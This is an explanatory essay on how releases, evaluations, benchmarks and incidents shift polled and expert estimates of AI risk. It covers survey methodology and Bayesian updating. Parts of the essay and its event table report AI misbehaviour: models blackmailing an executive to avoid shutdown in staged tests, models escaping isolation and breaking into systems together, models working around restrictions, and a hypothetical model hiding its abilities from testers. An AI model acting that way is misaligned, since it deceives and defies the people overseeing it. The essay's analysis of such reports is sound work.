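# Which events move public and expert estimates of AI risk

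## What it means for an event to move an estimate of AI risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become much more capable since 2023, but some measures of public concern about them have stayed flat or fallen. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), 52% of US adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in both 2023 and 2026. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%.

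In most of the debate, AI risk means the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, with human extinction as the extreme case. Nobody can measure that chance directly, so pollsters, academics and forecasting groups ask people about it and repeat their questions to see whether the answers change. An event moves an estimate only if the estimate would have been different without it. Estimates can rise for reasons unrelated to the latest news. They can also stay level while people are still paying attention, because one piece of news raised them and another lowered them.

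### Concern, risk probability and priority

People use "estimate" to mean three different things, and an event can change one without changing the others.

Concern is how worried respondents say they are, and it can't be converted into a probability. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Respondents might be thinking of job losses, fake videos, or a child's homework. The question in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) is limited to AI ending the human race. In April 2023, 19% of US adults said they were very concerned about that and 27% said they were somewhat concerned. Even these answers reflect temperament and the severity of the outcome as well as how likely respondents think it is. Someone who puts the chance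 of extinction at 1% may be very concerned because everyone would die, while a calmer person who puts it at 20% may be only somewhat concerned.

Pew's format also sets concern against excitement, but the two can grow together. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, a chapter of a yearly report on AI, reports that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who say these products make them nervous rose to 52%. A question that asks only which feeling is stronger could miss both changes.

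Risk probability is the chance a respondent gives to a defined bad outcome by a defined date. For example, AI risk researcher Joe Carlsmith reports in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that in 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%. Because this estimate has a specific outcome and deadline, another person can disagree with it precisely. Most polls of the public are less precise and ask only whether an outcome is "likely."

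Priority is how high a respondent ranks AI among the issues that matter to them. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in polling described in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, though it had gained more over the past year than any other issue.

Results of the three kinds can seem to contradict each other. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents in September 2026 were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. A few months earlier, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that only 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Different samples and wordings may explain part of the gap between concern and perceived likelihood. They can't explain the gap between likelihood and priority,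 because the same 3,008 voters answered both questions. Of those voters, 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

A nurse might tell a pollster that AI has a 20% chance of wiping out humanity this century, add that she doesn't lose sleep over it, and then vote on rent and hospital staffing. Her risk probability is high, but her concern and priority are low. Her brother, an illustrator who has lost half his commissions to image generators, could be the reverse. He worries about AI every day and votes on it, yet he thinks talk of extinction is silly and would put the chance near zero. A wave of layoffs in publishing would raise his concern but not hers, and would give neither of them much reason to change their estimate of the chance of extinction.

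### Four kinds of event

The events that might move these estimates fall into four broad kinds. The most familiar is the capability release, when a company puts out a new model and the public discovers what it can do. Carlsmith describes what usually happens when a model such as GPT-4 appears. People try it and are impressed, and many who had not worried about existential risk become much more worried.

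Dangerous-capability evaluations get less attention. They test whether a model can help with or carry out serious harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. Evaluators might measure whether a novice gets further with a hazardous laboratory procedure when a model helps, or whether the model can break into a practice network by itself. Such results provide fairly specific evidence about one route to disaster, and they can be alarming without producing any images for the news to show.

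Autonomy benchmarks track how much work a model can do without a person stepping in. The best known comes from METR, a research group that tests advanced AI, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for models going back to 2019. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% success would finish about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The tasks come from research and software engineering, so the time horizon doesn't measure performance on most other kinds of work. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks but acknowledged that relatively few of them were still too hard for the latest models. Once models can complete nearly all of a benchmark's tasks, it can stop producing news even while the models keep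 improving.

The fourth kind of event is a publicized incident in which an AI system did something its makers did not want. In February 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing became briefly famous for manipulating and threatening people. More recently, METR investigated how AI agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

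The amount of attention an event gets is separate from how much it bears on catastrophic risk. A surface embarrassment makes an AI system or its maker look foolish or offensive but is little evidence of the system's power to cause catastrophe. Risk-relevant evidence is a finding that would be clearly more likely if catastrophic risk were high than if it were low. Incidents can be either, and many are some of both. Carlsmith did not think Bing's deception and blackmail were the centrally worrying sort, though he added that they hardly seemed like good news. In the hacking incident, the break-in itself matters less than what the agents were trying to do and whether they understood that they should not. Capability releases also vary in how much evidence they provide. An unadvertised gain in long-range planning might add a good deal to the case that catastrophic risk is high, while a charming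 new voice adds almost nothing.

### Bayes' rule and the size of a change

"Clearly more likely" needs a number before anyone can say how far an estimate should move. Probability theory supplies one through Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule:

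odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, however dramatic the evidence is.

Suppose an observer gives a 5% chance to the hypothesis that AI causes a catastrophe by some set date. Her odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. A company's chatbot then insults its users for a weekend. She thinks an episode like this was 99% likely in any given year if the hypothesis is true, and 90% likely if it is false, because chatbots misbehave in safe worlds too. She multiplies her odds by the ratio 99/90, or 1.1, which raises them to about 0.058, a probability of about 5.5%.

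Now suppose evaluators instead report that a leading model hid its abilities from its testers when it had something to gain. She thinks such a finding is 60% likely in the first kind of world and 20% likely in the second. The ratio of 3 raises her odds to about 0.158, which is a probability of about 13.6%. (All these inputs are invented.) The chatbot episode was more likely than this finding under the catastrophe hypothesis, 99% against 60%, but it moved her estimate far less because it was nearly as likely under the opposite hypothesis. Judging an event therefore requires asking both how likely it would be if AI were dangerous and how likely it would be if AI were not, and people find the first question easier to remember.

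Small ratios can be multiplied together only if the episodes are independent. Twelve independent episodes at 1.1 each would have a combined ratio of slightly more than 3, enough to match the evaluation result. Chatbot embarrassments are seldom independent, because they tend to share causes, such as a rushed launch or a model that goes along with whatever a user suggests. Once an observer has accounted for the cause, she learns almost nothing new from the fifth example.

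The weak point in this approach is the source of the likelihoods. In medicine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a test's likelihoods come from its record of detecting the disease in people who have it and ruling it out in people who don't. Two doctors who disagree about how common the disease is can therefore still agree on how strongly a positive result supports the diagnosis. Nobody has a record of worlds with and without AI catastrophes, so the likelihood ratio for an AI event rests on argument, and two careful people may disagree about it as much as they do about the prior.

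### Events that people saw coming

The observer who learned that a model had hidden its abilities should also have considered how a clean report would have changed her estimate. If the evaluators had looked and found nothing, the ratio would have been 40/80, or 0.5, and her probability would have dropped to about 2.6%. Before the report, she thought a bad finding was 22% likely and a clean one 78% likely. Weighted by those chances, her two possible updated probabilities average 5%, the same as her starting estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) names the general rule that the probabilities a person might hold after seeing the evidence must average to the one they hold now. A result that someone strongly expects can therefore move them only a little, while an unlikely one has to move them much more.

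Carlsmith applies this to a product launch. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model, will be "scary smart." If it is, this person will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their probability today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% plus 0.2 × 10%, which is 42%. Their estimate will rise by 8 points if the model is scary smart and fall by 32 if it isn't. If they were 99% sure it would be scary smart, today's figure would be 49.6%, and being proved right would add less than half a point. If they were certain, being proved right would add nothing, because they would expect the same event whichever hypothesis about AI risk is true, making the likelihood ratio 1.

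An event that everyone could foresee should not change a calibrated estimate, meaning one whose stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. An estimate can also stay the same for other reasons, which can't be distinguished from the numbers alone. Three people might each have said 10% in both 2023 and 2026. One had studied the trend in AI progress and already accounted for models about as good as the ones that arrived. Another never noticed those models. The third followed every release and decided that none of them affected the risk of catastrophe.

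A question asked in advance would distinguish the three. Suppose a surveyor had asked them in 2023 how capable they expected AI to be by 2026, and what chance of catastrophe they would give if it became that capable. The first would already have had an answer that matched what they said later. The answer to the second part is a conditional forecast, a probability given on the assumption that a stated event happens.

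An estimate that rises gently over time can also be reasonable. Carlsmith borrows an example from AI risk researcher Katja Grace about a boatman on a river. The boatman thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles on, and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if there is one, is big enough to kill him, so he puts his risk of death at 8%. A mile down, there will be a sign if the river is safe. He expects to see no sign, and when he sees none, his estimate rises to 10%, as he predicted. Someone who thinks very advanced AI is probable but not certain, and that the danger is modest if it comes, should likewise expect to grow somewhat more worried as the technology arrives. But nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold.

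Real people, including Carlsmith, break these limits. He more than doubled his own 5% estimate soon after publishing it, and he doubted that new evidence explained the change. His old figure had implied about a 92% chance of coming through safely if powerful AI systems were built, and he realized that he would not feel nearly that safe when looking at such a system. Some changes in an estimate correct an earlier mistake, and attributing them to an event would be wrong.

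Concern is even less constrained than stated probabilities, since no theorem governs feelings. Carlsmith had expected rapid progress, so he had little reason to change his explicit beliefs when he first tried the models of early 2023, but he still had a strong gut reaction. He also noticed the opposite reaction, in which something people once dreaded arrives, their daily lives look the same, and they conclude that it can't have been the frightening thing after all. Measured concern can therefore jump after an event that poll respondents had fully expected, or stay flat after one that ought to have alarmed them. This makes correct anticipation a much less natural explanation for unchanged concern than for unchanged probabilities.

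## How to choose polls and surveys that can show a change

Linking a change in opinion to an event takes at least two measurements made in the same way, one before the event and one after. Most surveys about AI cover only a single moment, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026), and opinion data that stay comparable over many years are rare.

### What a series needs

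A question's wording, its answer options and the questions asked before it have to stay the same from wave to wave. Since November 2021, Pew Research Center has asked in six waves whether AI makes people feel more excited or more concerned. The 2021 version began with a definition of AI and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs," a phrase that Pew later dropped. Pew still reports all six waves as one trend, but December 2022, the first wave with the current wording, is a safer starting point.

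Each wave also has to reach the same population in a similar way. Pew's panel surveys were entirely online until June 2024, while the June 2026 wave included some telephone interviews. A few telephone interviews are unlikely to explain a large change but might contribute to a small one.

Field dates, the days on which interviews took place, matter more than publication dates. Pew did its latest interviews on June 22–28, 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported results on August 18, and Pew published another article from the same survey on September 16. Someone who went by publication dates might attribute the results to an incident in July or count one survey as two.

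The waves must also be close together, because any cause of a change between two waves must fall in the window between them. Pew's window from December 2022 to the end of July 2023 lasted more than seven months. It included the releases of GPT-4, Google's Bard and Bing's chatbot, as well as two widely signed letters about the dangers of AI, and researchers cannot separate their effects using Pew's totals. Pollsters can't schedule a survey just before an event they don't expect, so they can get a short window around one only by asking often. YouGov updates its trackers on automation and robot intelligence twice a year, which still leaves windows of about six months.

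### What the main series ask

Pew, YouGov, Quinnipiac and Gallup survey the public. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of its 2023 survey. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers LEAP's eighth wave, from 2026.

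| Series | What respondents give | Kind of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Whether AI in daily life makes them more excited, more concerned, or both equally | Concern, relative to excitement |
| YouGov | How concerned they are that AI will end the human race | Concern about extinction |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | How concerned they are about AI; whether it will do more good or more harm in their daily lives | Concern; an overall verdict |
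| Gallup | Whether AI does more harm, more good, or equal amounts | An overall verdict |
| Grace and colleagues (AI Impacts) | The probability that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad | Risk probability |
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | Forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040 and of when AI will reach stated levels | Forecasts of impact and timelines |

Asking whether AI does more harm than good comes closer to measuring concern than risk probability or priority, but a respondent can think AI does more harm than good without worrying about it. The LEAP questions in the table produce numbers, but timelines forecast capability, not harm.

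Even in the AI Impacts survey, only one version of the question meets the strict definition of risk probability. Grace and colleagues gave three versions to random groups of researchers, and the other two had no deadline, while this one asked about the next 100 years. It was new in 2023, so any comparison with 2022 has to use questions without a deadline.

Numerical answers are sensitive to wording too. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. When the question was instead about human inability to control AI causing the same outcome, the median answer was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from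 AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when respondents saw examples of the odds of other unlikely events. A series of surveys can still show change if the format stays the same.

### What a middle answer does

Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys of US adults in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. All five found more negative than positive views of AI, but the size of the gap depended heavily on whether the pollster offered a middle answer.

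In May 2026, 52% of Gallup's respondents chose the middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, while 39% said more harm and 9% said more good. Quinnipiac University (2026) offered no middle answer in its March 2026 poll, and 55% said more harm and 34% said more good. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by more than four to one in Gallup's results but by only about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. The middle answer may not explain all of that difference, because Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives and interviewed them by telephone. To isolate the effect of the middle answer, a pollster would have to offer it to a random half of the same sample.

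A middle answer also affects what a change means. When Pew's "more concerned" share jumped in 2023, the share who felt equally concerned and excited fell from 46% to 36%. Many of the newly "more concerned" may have been concerned all along and lost some of their excitement. If Pew had offered only two answers, they might have chosen concern both times, and the "more concerned" share would have risen less. But a forced choice can also make evenly balanced people seem to have changed their minds when their views have barely moved.

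### Concern mixes likelihood with severity

A common criticism of the question "How concerned are you?" is that it doesn't separate how likely an outcome seems from how bad it would be. In conversation, people try to work out what a questioner means, and many would take a question about human extinction as asking whether they oppose it, however unlikely they think it is.

Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% calling for substantial or extreme concern, while 73% said the same about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. Grace and colleagues acknowledged that these answers don't show whether respondents thought false information was worse or just more likely.

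In April 2023, YouGov asked separately about the likelihood of nine possible causes of human extinction and people's concern about them. For AI the results nearly matched, with 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely to end humanity and 46% at least somewhat concerned. For an act of God, the figures were 62% for likelihood and 42% for concern. A close match for AI in one wave therefore doesn't guarantee that concern will follow perceived likelihood in the next.

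Concern about extinction can rise between survey waves even if people think it no more likely and no worse than before, because a film or a frightening news story can make it more vivid. Answers to Pew's question about daily life are an even weaker guide to perceived likelihood, because respondents can have a different harm in mind each time.

Questions about likelihood also have a weakness, because respondents decide for themselves what "likely" means and may pay little attention to the deadline. In the same YouGov poll, 51% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years. For the next ten years, a period a hundred times shorter, the share was still 18%.

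In its poll of May 29 to June 3, 2026, The Argument asked the same voters how likely they thought extinction from AI was and which issues mattered most to them. It found that 27% thought extinction likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Because the same people answered both questions, the poll could show that nearly all of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two, which two separate polls could not have shown.

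Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that AI's danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. They noted that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Jain compared this with abortion, where he thought polls had understated the reaction to the end of *Roe v. Wade* until it happened. If they are right, the priority people give the issue could jump after a crisis even if their estimates of the risk barely changed. Testing that would require asking the same questions about priority and risk before and after a crisis.

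### How big a change has to be

Two samples from an unchanged population will still give slightly different results, because they contain different people. The standard error of the difference between two shares measures the typical size of that accidental gap:

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two waves, written as fractions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people interviewed. Pollsters conventionally call a change statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If opinion had not changed, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 20.

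For two polls of 1,000 people each with results near 50%, each of the two terms is 0.25/1,000, or 0.00025. Their sum is 0.0005, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.0224. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0438, so the results must differ by about 4.4 percentage points to show a change. With 300 people in each poll and results near 30%, each term is 0.21/300, or 0.0007, the standard error is 0.0374, and the required difference is about 7.3 points. Even large surveys can have samples this small for subgroups such as young adults, which are often the subject of headlines.

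Weighting increases the difference needed to show a change. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others to make the sample match the population, which reduces bias but makes the results more variable. Statisticians call this increase in variability the design effect. Langer Research's *MoE Machine*, an online calculator, shows how to allow for it by dividing the sample size by the design effect, so 1,000 interviews with a design effect of 1.5 count as 667. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a design effect of 1.67 for its summer survey of 1,320 US adults. With that design effect, the required differences of 4.4 and 7.3 points rise to 5.7 and 9.5.

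If both polls publish margins of error that already allow for weighting, a quick way to get the margin for the change between them is to square the two margins, add the squares and take the square root. For the Annenberg survey, for example, the center interviewed about half of the respondents between June 16 and 28 and the rest between July 7 and 19, so a researcher could compare the halves to study an event on July 1. But each half has a margin of about 5 points, so the event would have to move an answer by about 7 points to stand out from chance.

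Large samples help, but even they may not be enough to confirm a small change. Pew's "more concerned" share rose from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026. With 5,023 and 3,488 respondents, a difference must be about 2.2 points to be statistically significant at the 95% level, and weighting raises that threshold, so this rise could be due to chance.

Some changes will appear significant by chance. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* notes that about 30 of 590 national polls on the 2012 presidential race would be expected to miss the true figure by more than their margin of error. An analyst who checks 20 AI questions after an incident should likewise expect about one to show a "significant" change even if the incident had no effect. Pew advises waiting to see whether other surveys find the same thing.

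A change that passes the test may have a cause other than the event. In early April 2023, shortly after technology leaders called in an open letter for a six-month pause in some AI development, YouGov asked 20,810 adults about such a pause, and 69% were in favor. Days later it asked about a third of a new sample of 1,000 the same question, and 61% were in favor. Mainly because the second group was so small, a difference must be a little over 5 points to pass the test, so chance is unlikely to explain the 8-point drop. Interest in the letter may have faded. But YouGov had also changed the questions that came before this one and surveyed adult citizens instead of all adults, and we can't tell from the two results which of these mattered.

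### Asking the same people again

Most trends in AI opinion come from repeated cross-sections, which sample the population anew in each wave. Pew, Gallup and YouGov draw respondents from standing panels, but they usually report totals for each wave rather than changes in each person's answers. A panel study follows the same people, which removes most of the chance differences between samples and makes a change easier to detect. If two waves are the same size and people's answers correlate at 0.5 between them, the standard error of the change is about 30% smaller than it would be with separate samples.

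The Annenberg Public Policy Center measured change both between full samples and among people who answered twice. Of the 1,330 people it interviewed in February and March 2026, 1,241 answered again in June and July. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the US fell by 2.4 percentage points between the full samples (95% confidence interval: a fall of 7.2 to a rise of 2.4) and by 1.4 points among those who answered twice (a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3). The second interval is about a quarter narrower, but both include zero. Opposition to new data centers in respondents' own areas rose by about 12 points on either measure, well beyond what chance would explain.

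Surveying the same people again also reveals changes that cancel out in the totals. Answers about AI's impact on the US had a correlation of only 0.64 between the two waves, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Some respondents moved up the scale and others moved down while the total barely changed, although careless answers would also lower the correlation.

Panels have drawbacks. People drop out, and those who stay may start paying more attention to AI because researchers keep asking them about it. A panel can also go a long time before repeating a question. LEAP first asked about AI's impact on society by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and did not ask again until its eighth wave, in 2026.

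### Common errors

It is easy to mistake a difference in question wording for a change in opinion. In Quinnipiac University Poll's survey of March 19–23, 2026, 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Between March 31 and April 2, YouGov (2026) asked people to select all the feelings they had about advances in AI from a list, and 47% selected "concerned." Plotted on one chart, the two figures would appear to show concern falling by 33 points in little more than a week.

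Comparing similar questions from the same pollster can be just as misleading. YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but that result doesn't belong in its series about AI. YouGov (2025) also asked people to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. AI's share could fall because a war led more people to pick nuclear weapons, even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

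Another error is to read a single wave as a trend. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, and said the finding followed recent warnings about rogue AI agents. It gave no earlier result for that question, so the figure can't show that the warnings raised concern. Quinnipiac did ask in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers changed little.

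Analysts also overlook changes in who answers. AI Impacts drew its 2022 sample from two conferences and its 2023 sample from six venues, although Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. Only 15% of the researchers they contacted took part in 2023, and a change in which researchers reply could be mistaken for a change in opinion. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that the countries in Ipsos's yearly AI survey have varied since 2022, so the worldwide average can change even if no country's views do. Weighting can also affect results. Quinnipiac University (2026) weighted a July poll to party identification and the 2024 presidential vote as well as to census data, and anyone comparing its waves should check that each used the same method.

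People who have no opinion can cause the same problem. The share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, while the share offering no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Up to 7 points of the rise could have come from people forming an opinion for the first time.

Roser left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can give badly biased results. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, only 3% did. YouGov's extinction series uses an opt-in panel, so its levels are less trustworthy and the sampling test applies only loosely. The series can still show a change if the panel's bias stays about the same from wave to wave, but that assumption becomes harder to defend over several years.

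## How to judge how much an event should change the estimate

Repeated surveys can show that estimates changed during a period. Whether they should have changed depends on what happened in that period and how strongly those events suggest that AI will cause a catastrophe. It helps to list the events before looking at the polls, because almost any jump in a poll has some news story near it. In the list below, "reach" is a rough judgment based on the kinds of outlet that covered each event.

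| Date | Event | Kind | What it showed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Capability release | A chatbot could write fluently on almost any subject | Worldwide |
| Feb 2023 | Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatens users | Incident (surface embarrassment) | A hasty launch; little about capability | Worldwide |
| Mar 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Capability release | Large gains on professional exams | Worldwide |
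| Mar 2025 | METR publishes its first time horizons | Autonomy benchmark | Steady doubling, to nearly an hour | Mostly specialists |
| Apr 2025 | Virology Capabilities Test | Dangerous-capability evaluation | A model outscored most expert virologists | Specialists, some general news |
| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under stricter biological safeguards | Capability release | Anthropic could not rule out a dangerous level of ability | Technology press |
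| May–June 2025 | Anthropic reports blackmail by models in staged tests | Evaluation of behavior | Models would harm people in contrived scenarios | General news |
| July 2025 | xAI's chatbot Grok praises Hitler | Incident (surface embarrassment) | Careless changes to a live product | Worldwide |
| Aug 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | Capability release | A time horizon of just over two hours | Worldwide, but specialists for the time horizon |
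| Early 2026 | METR measures Claude Opus 4.6 | Autonomy benchmark | A time horizon of roughly 12 hours, very uncertain | Specialists |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic withholds Mythos from general release | Capability release, delayed | Caution at Anthropic | General news |
| June 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the US government restricts both | Capability release; government decision | Official worry, without published reasons | Worldwide |
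| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses its models' break-in at Hugging Face | Incident | Models defeated their isolation and worked together | Worldwide |
| July–Sept 2026 | Anthropic, Meta and Google disclose break-ins during tests | Incident | Models attacked real systems through connections left open by mistake | Worldwide |
| Aug 2026 | UK testers report unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 | Incident | The behavior could be frequent, not freakish | General news |
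| Oct 2026 | Anthropic reports unintended actions on real websites | Incident | Models worked around restrictions in other settings too | Business and technology press |
| Nov 2026 | METR reports on AI research at Anthropic and updates its time horizons | Autonomy benchmark | Faster progress, with judgment lagging | Specialists, technology press |

### Releases, tests and chatbot scandals

ChatGPT surprised the public more than it surprised specialists. It ran on a model much like ones developers were already using, so the main change was that anyone could try it. GPT-4 was a bigger advance in capability. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10%. Neither release gave much evidence about how a model would behave when unmonitored.

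The two chatbot scandals had ordinary causes. Bing's outbursts tended to come in long conversations, and Microsoft soon limited their length. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the instructions for Grok, which then posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler." The company deleted posts, apologized and blamed the change. The posts showed no ability that ordinary people lack.

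The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, got much less attention. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% and beat 94% of the experts it was compared with. This was evidence that o3 has knowledge few people have, but the test didn't measure whether it could guide a novice through an experiment.

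A month later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards to stop it from helping with biological and similar weapons. Anthropic called this a precaution and said it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the relevant threshold, according to the announcement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude 4 You*. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Such decisions are weaker evidence of danger than they look, because a careful company would take the same step for a dangerous model as for one it had not finished testing.

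Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 included the company's first detailed assessment of misalignment, meaning behavior that goes against what developers or users intend. In one staged scenario, a model threatened to reveal an executive's affair after reading emails suggesting that it would be shut down. The Jerusalem Post reported blackmail and similar misconduct in as many as 96% of tested scenarios. Researchers built those scenarios to provoke the behavior, so the figure doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use. Anthropic later reported substantial progress in reducing misbehavior in the original blackmail tests.

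In spring 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release. Some forecasters in LEAP's ninth wave took this as evidence that dangerous capabilities already existed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The test results behind a decision like this deserve more weight than the decision itself, since a company may also withhold a model to limit its legal risk or because the model costs too much to run.

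On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company responded by disabling both models for everyone. The department withdrew the order on June 30, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

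An order like this could be strong evidence if officials had seen something the public had not. But The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it had received no specific details of the security concern. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) also noted that the Defense Department had labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March. Poor relations with the government could have made an order more likely regardless of what the models could do, which lowers the order's value as evidence about them.

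### Time horizons since 2025

METR's first results, in March 2025, put the best model's time horizon at nearly an hour at 50% success and showed it doubling about every seven months. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that August, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, according to a post by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

That was a record, but also evidence against the fastest forecasts. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments that models might have reached time horizons of eight hours by then. Time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the historical 210 or so, but without any very large jump. Someone who had given real weight to that possibility should have expected slower progress after seeing GPT-5 than they had before, while a newspaper reader might have heard only that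 AI had broken another record.

The next surprise was in the opposite direction. In January 2026, AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative.

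The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons had kept doubling every seven months, they would have grown from five hours to about 6.4 hours between the two models, which is inside the interval. So the measurement favored faster progress but did not rule out the old trend. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them researchers had guessed how long a person would need.

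The time horizons are shorter at 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth wave opened on April 20, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on May 8 METR added a preview of Mythos, with a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

Equal multiples of task length don't represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By that measure, the gains since early 2025 represent more progress than the same multiples would have a few years earlier.

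*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's new tasks included some that depend on judgment, such as designing evaluations of AI. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models had improved most on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

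Two weeks earlier, METR had estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes the central finding as progress at about twice its earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because outsiders can't assess the redacted evidence, they can only take into account that METR reached this conclusion after seeing it.

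### What the companies reported about the break-ins

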